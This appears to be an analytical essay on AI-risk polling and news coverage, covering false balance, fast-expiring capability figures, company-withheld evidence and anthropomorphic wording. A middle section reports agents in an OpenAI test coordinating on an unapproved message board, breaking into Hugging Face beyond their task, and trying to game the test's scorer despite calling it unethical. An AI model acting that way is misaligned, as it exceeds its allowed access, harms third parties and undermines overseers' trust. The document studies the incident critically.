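Its most useful finding may be that participants in the first round supported all six policies it tested, including having companies report dangerous incidents and install a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about AI catastrophe. Their doubts were mostly about whether the policies would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself, and most of them favored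 a binding international agreement. Conservatives also preferred specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation".

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised great improvements in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of the claims. This is a small piece of evidence that optimism about AI can fail to persuade people even without a competing warning.

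### What the September polls can and can't show

In September 2026, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. A CBS News/YouGov survey in May had found that most people, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so the concern about jobs predates the warnings.

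In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders report in their Associated Press story on the poll that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

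These are large majorities, but earlier polls found similar ones. Pew's 63 percent from February is not quite comparable, because another 16 percent said they were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Among those who gave an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly", compared with about 65 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. The two surveys give no sign of a rise, but the lower figure probably does not mean opinion softened, because people who are unsure may say "about right" when a pollster presses them to choose. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

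Support for caution was also strong in 2025. In a Fox News poll that December, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an Axios Harris poll, 77 percent wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress (The Daily Beast, 2025, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*). Both questions make caution easy to choose, since few people will say that a company should rush and make mistakes.

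Support for stopping AI depends a lot on which other options the pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than people. A respondent who agrees to a pause when asked about it alone may still choose "slow" over "stop" when offered both. The CBS result therefore doesn't show that support for a pause fell.

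Even if pollsters had asked the same question before and after the warnings, a change in the answers would not show the effect of news coverage alone. Voters might have found the executives' call for a slowdown important however calmly reporters described it. Around the same time, people were also learning about the Hugging Face attack, using newer AI models, and arguing over data centers near their homes.

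Opinion of AI was also worsening before September. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans in a March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, and 59 percent wanted strict regulation. A further rise in October might only have continued the trend.

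President Trump's reaction also makes the effect of the warnings harder to measure. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observed that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. In AP-NORC's September poll, Labow reports, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump's posts may have widened this gap. If so, the warnings could have moved Democrats one way while his reply moved Republicans the other, with little change in the total. But Democrats and Republicans gave almost equal importance to keeping AI under human control.

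A survey that interviewed the same people in August and October, and recorded which news they followed, would be more informative. Researchers could then compare viewers of NBC, which opened with warnings of doom, with viewers of CBS, which stressed the dispute over regulation. People choose their networks, though, and many viewers would have seen Coxon's posts anyway, so researchers would still have to allow for both.

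The AP-NORC poll does show a problem that Witte's model would predict. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. Many people evidently want the government to control AI but doubt that it will. A law that visibly worked might reduce that doubt, but more warnings about the danger would not.

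## What makes balanced coverage hard when the technology moves this fast?

A correct figure about AI can be badly out of date within six months, and AI companies hold much of the evidence reporters need to check it. Experts also disagree widely about the gravest risks, so reporters can't rely on a consensus. Even a careful newsroom may mislead its readers under these conditions. Newsrooms also have to decide what they mean by balance, because people use the word in at least three ways.

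### What "balance" can mean

Suppose a television producer has ten minutes to cover Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. She could balance the segment by giving equal time to Hubinger and Huang, who thinks AI's risks are overblown. She could instead divide the time according to the evidence for each view, which might leave one of them with a minute. Or she could give a full account of the uncertainty by explaining what researchers know, what they don't know and why informed people disagree, regardless of who speaks longest.

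Equal space is the easiest kind of balance to apply, since a producer only has to time each side. But it can lead to false balance, which means treating two positions as equals when the evidence for them is unequal. The best-known example is from climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. By 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Someone who relied on these newspapers could easily have thought that scientists were evenly split.

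The usual remedy is to divide space in proportion to the evidence. The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody called this "weight-of-evidence" reporting, in which reporters tell readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. A climate reporter can do this because scientists have summarized the evidence in one place, but no comparable summary exists for the risk of human extinction from AI.

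The nearest thing is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. A reporter could not use these answers to dismiss either Hubinger or his critics as fringe. The researchers were also estimating the chance of a future event, whereas thermometers had already recorded the warming. They answered when AI was much less capable than it is now.

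False balance can still occur on narrower questions. For example, nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a program that gave equal time to someone who denied it would mislead viewers. Reporters can apply the lesson from climate coverage to individual claims, but not to "AI risk" as a whole. Equal space can also leave people out, as when a debate between someone who predicts doom and someone who predicts salvation excludes Kapoor and colleagues' "missing quadrant".

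### Figures that expire

The most quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If a trend doubles every d months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of

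2^(t / d)

An article that still gives 27 hours in May 2027, six months later, will be about three times too low if the trend continues. The true figure would be around 85 hours. The table compares this rate with the slower one that news reports commonly gave in early 2026:

| Age of the figure | Too low by, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Too low by, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
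| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 102 times | 11 times |

Newspapers can update a figure in days, but books and academic studies often take a year or two to appear, so their descriptions of what AI can do may be out of date by the time they come out.

The growth rate can go out of date too. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR has since revised that rate, and the report also misreads the measure, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology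 Review, notes that people often misinterpreted the original chart, and gives its doubling time as four months. Seven, four and 3.6 months can all be correct, because they describe different periods and sets of tasks, but a reader who sees all three could reasonably suspect a mistake.

Sometimes the tests used to measure AI performance become outdated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By November METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If a reporter compares a figure from before the change with one from after it, the difference may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

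Reassuring claims go out of date just as quickly. In September 2026, Gebru and Bender argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs by AI were less novel than they looked. That may have been fair about those results, but anyone who took it as a verdict on what AI could do in mathematics would have been badly wrong two months later. That November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude.

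### When opposite headlines are both true

In the same month as that proof, a team mainly from Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of things most people find easy. The team gave 18 models 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly.

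The researchers then worked out how often a model would get everything right over 16 attempts, four at each variant in a group. For the same five models, the average was 86 percent. One reporter could write that the best AI hardly ever fails at easy questions, and another that it can't be relied on for about one easy task in seven. The first account matters more to someone who asks a chatbot a question and can spot a silly answer, while a company that plans to run the same check thousands of times without supervision should care more about the second.

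If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 attempts right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual result was much better, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

People got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, so a third reporter could write that AI beats people. But the selection of questions affected both scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a panel had failed, which lowered the models' scores, and dropped those that fewer than three out of four people had solved, which raised the people's scores. They also had each person answer a question only once, so the 90.8 percent doesn't measure how consistent people are.

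METR's November results showed a similar contrast. Models had improved rapidly at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The next day, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures and 41 times longer than Google's. He attributed the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. His data are a good reason not to tell readers that AI can take over any job that fits within 27 hours. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, so his title overstates his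 evidence.

### Evidence that companies control

Naam could make his comparison only because OpenAI and Google chose to publish their data. On many questions, reporters have to rely on a company's word or on outsiders it has let in, and those outsiders can't always share what they saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

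Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. This reason is plausible, especially for a company worried about a race. Newsroom America reports that the study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which led to fears that AI would soon improve itself without people. Because of the redactions, readers had to take that estimate largely on trust. METR itself warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but a short news item can easily leave out that caveat.

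After an accident, companies may also stay silent while they investigate. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions about the attack, saying the company was still investigating. That was probably true, but editors could not wait for the investigation to end before covering such a big story.

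### What an extinction estimate measures

A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Hubinger cannot check his estimate this way because no civilization has faced the same danger before, so his number is a personal judgment, as he said himself.

Waiting until 2036 would do little to show whose forecast was better. If humanity survives, that would only slightly favor a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.1 percent chance over one who gave it 10 percent, because they gave survival probabilities of 99.9 and 90 percent.

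Wording also affects such judgments. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Others, who were asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the difference suggests that many of the experts had no firm number in mind.

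A newsroom that refused to print such estimates would withhold something important, because readers should know that a senior safety researcher thinks his own field could kill them. It would be more useful to print the number with the outcome it refers to, the deadline and the reasoning behind it. The difficulty, as the columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* a week after Coxon's resignation, is that "No one knows" whether AI is about to end humanity, not even the people making the predictions.

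### Three versions of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each working through a task on its own. OpenAI intended to keep these agents apart from each other and off the internet. But it used fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

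Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers.

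OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, August 26, adds details about the company's role. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI was not running its software for monitoring the agents' written reasoning on these tests, and says the software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, so none of this effort improved their results.

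A reporter could have turned the incident into very different stories. The alarmed and dismissive versions below are composites, and few commentators would accept every line of either:

| Claim | Alarmed | Dismissive | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | The AI turned on its makers | OpenAI had poor security, and the AI is beside the point | OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards, and the agents exploited weaknesses that were unknown at the time |
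| Whether people ordered it | The AI chose its own target and mission | People set the task, so people did the hacking | People set a cybersecurity task, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| Why it happened | The agents wanted to escape human control | Software has no reasons | The agents' written reasoning mostly concerned how to trick the scorer |
| How well the agents cooperated | They formed a single hive mind | They left a few files in a shared folder | They divided up work and pooled discoveries, but some got in each other's way and some refused to take part |
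| What damage they did | The world narrowly avoided a catastrophe | Nothing worth a headline | They gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data; OpenAI's customer data was unaffected |
| What it means | The next such incident could be the end | OpenAI should fix its settings and move on | Agents can do serious harm that nobody ordered when safeguards are weak, but one incident can't show how likely a catastrophe is |

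Real commentators took parts of each position. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Gebru and Bender argue that the incident was essentially a security failure, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins describes OpenAI's initial statement as a public relations announcement first and an apology second.

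Whether the proportionate version is closer to the alarmed or the dismissive one depends on the issue. It is much closer to the alarmed one on cooperation, because hundreds of agents achieved together what each probably could not have done alone. On the company's responsibility, it takes a good deal from the dismissive one. Its account of the agents' reasons supports neither, since agents that wanted to escape would have had little interest in how a test awarded marks.

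It also has weak points. The claim that monitoring would have caught the attack comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it already had the solution, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how effective the safeguards were. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They say that any important redaction is marked in the text. The evidence about why the agents acted as they did comes largely from what they wrote while they worked, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behavior.

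Nobody outside OpenAI knew enough in July to write the right-hand column. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published later that month, said the models had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. That was a reasonable reading of what was public then, though the August report largely corrected it. The Platformer piece's main complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied, holds up better. A proportionate story in July would have had to say that the motive was unknown, which is hard to fit into a headline, and a rival outlet could easily have drawn more readers with a more definite story.

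### Can an AI system "go rogue"?

On September 23, 2026, two weeks into the new warnings, the Associated Press (AP) posted a reminder from its stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand." The AP told journalists to avoid giving these systems human characteristics and advised them to explain instead what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

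Anika Collier Navaroli defends this advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's internet after working out that the password was just a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had gone wild or escaped containment, and Navaroli thinks stories about agents "going rogue" are just as absurd. She argues that reporters who borrow the industry's humanizing language help companies avoid accountability for flaws that people designed into their products. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, Davis adds that such language can exaggerate the threat.

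The stylebook's post annoyed several people at AI companies. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes three of them. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people often use mental language without meaning it literally, as an AP film critic did in writing that the robot Optimus Prime mourns. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought it obvious that AI systems think and understand, given the mathematics they can do. All three work for companies that benefit when AI sounds impressive, but that doesn't weaken Shevlin's point.

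Avoiding mental words can also hide what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues report that agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" and joined in anyway. A reporter who follows the AP could write that the agents produced text calling the activity unethical and then issued commands that carried it out. This is accurate and keeps the most disturbing fact. But the investigators also found that the agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, which explains days of otherwise pointless effort. That explanation is very hard to follow without a word like "believed". Bender and Inie (2026) favor avoiding such language in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, but they admit that their alternatives can be clunky and longer.

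Navaroli's own example has a similar problem. She credits the child with good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and says she views the recent failures of AI companies the same way. But motivation is a human characteristic, so the comparison comes close to breaking the rule it supports.

Her case against "rogue" is stronger. The word suggests that the agents turned against OpenAI, whereas they were still trying to get a good score on the test it had given them. It also leaves out OpenAI's role. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would be the opposite mistake, because it sounds deliberate. Hutchins notes that the law on computer hacking depends on whether someone did it knowingly, so the choice of subject and verb can imply a verdict that no court has reached. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company ran without its usual safeguards" is longer, but it names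 the company, the action and the failure, and leaves open whether machines have minds.

### The view from the beat

Reporters describe AI as a hard subject to keep up with. *For reporters covering AI* (Sánchez, Rose and colleagues, 2026) presents the work of NPR's AI team as an increasingly important, fast-moving beat that is both tough and exciting to keep up with. In December, Drew (2026) joined Jared Perlo of NBC News on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode from the legal website Lawfare, to discuss the barriers they face and the stories they think deserve more coverage. Both have covered AI for years, but a general reporter who took over the story for a week in September had to learn the same material while the president was posting about it.

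The pace can wear down commentators too. Siegler complained in mid-September that almost every few hours, someone at a leading AI company said that its work would kill everyone. His family kept messaging him about it. He calls himself an outside observer, and the people asking him for answers presumably knew even less than he did.

A week later, Hugh Linehan of The Irish Times complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the same coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". This is partly unfair to reporters, because nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But many smaller questions have answers. NBC, which opened with a doomsday warning, and CBS, which presented a dispute over policy, could both have told viewers what the executives wanted the government to do and which of the warnings gave a date.

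According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part in an incident, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. Reporters could ask the company's press office the same questions on the first day and print the ones it declines to answer. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so many readers will never see the answers unless editors return to the subject.

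### Practices, and what readers make of them

Several habits would help with these difficulties, but researchers have tested only some of them on readers, and mostly with other subjects.

There is fairly direct evidence against giving both sides equal space. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had people read different news articles about the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read an article presenting both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. Reporters who cover a settled fact about AI should therefore say that it is settled. The experiment is less useful for deciding how to cover whether AI could cause human extinction, because experts really are divided on that.

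Stating uncertainty openly seems to reduce trust only slightly, at least when reporters use numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, made readers see it as less certain but hardly reduced their trust in it. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust somewhat more. This evidence suggests that a reporter could safely give a range for METR's time horizon. Readers may react differently to a range of opinions about extinction, because those opinions aren't statistical measurements.

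Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies and found that corrections reduce the influence of false information but don't eliminate it. Many people who read in July that the agents were stealing answers probably still think so. Marking a motive as unconfirmed from the start would be better than relying on a correction in August.

Some evidence bears on the AP's advice about wording, but it doesn't support that advice. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Bender and two colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, with or without humanizing language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanizing language. But the experiment measured trust in response to product descriptions, so it can't show whether "went rogue" makes readers more frightened of AI or less inclined to blame the company, the effects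 that worry Davis and Navaroli.

Other practices seem sensible but have had little or no direct testing in AI news. Reporters could date every figure about what AI can do, say whether it describes a model's best or consistent performance, and tell readers what a company refused to disclose. They could also check a big story claim by claim, as in the table above, instead of looking for one alarmed guest and one calm one. A large news website could test the effect of dating figures cheaply by showing half its visitors "up to 27 hours" and the other half "up to 27 hours as of November 2026, and doubling about every four months", then asking both groups in the spring what they think AI can do now.
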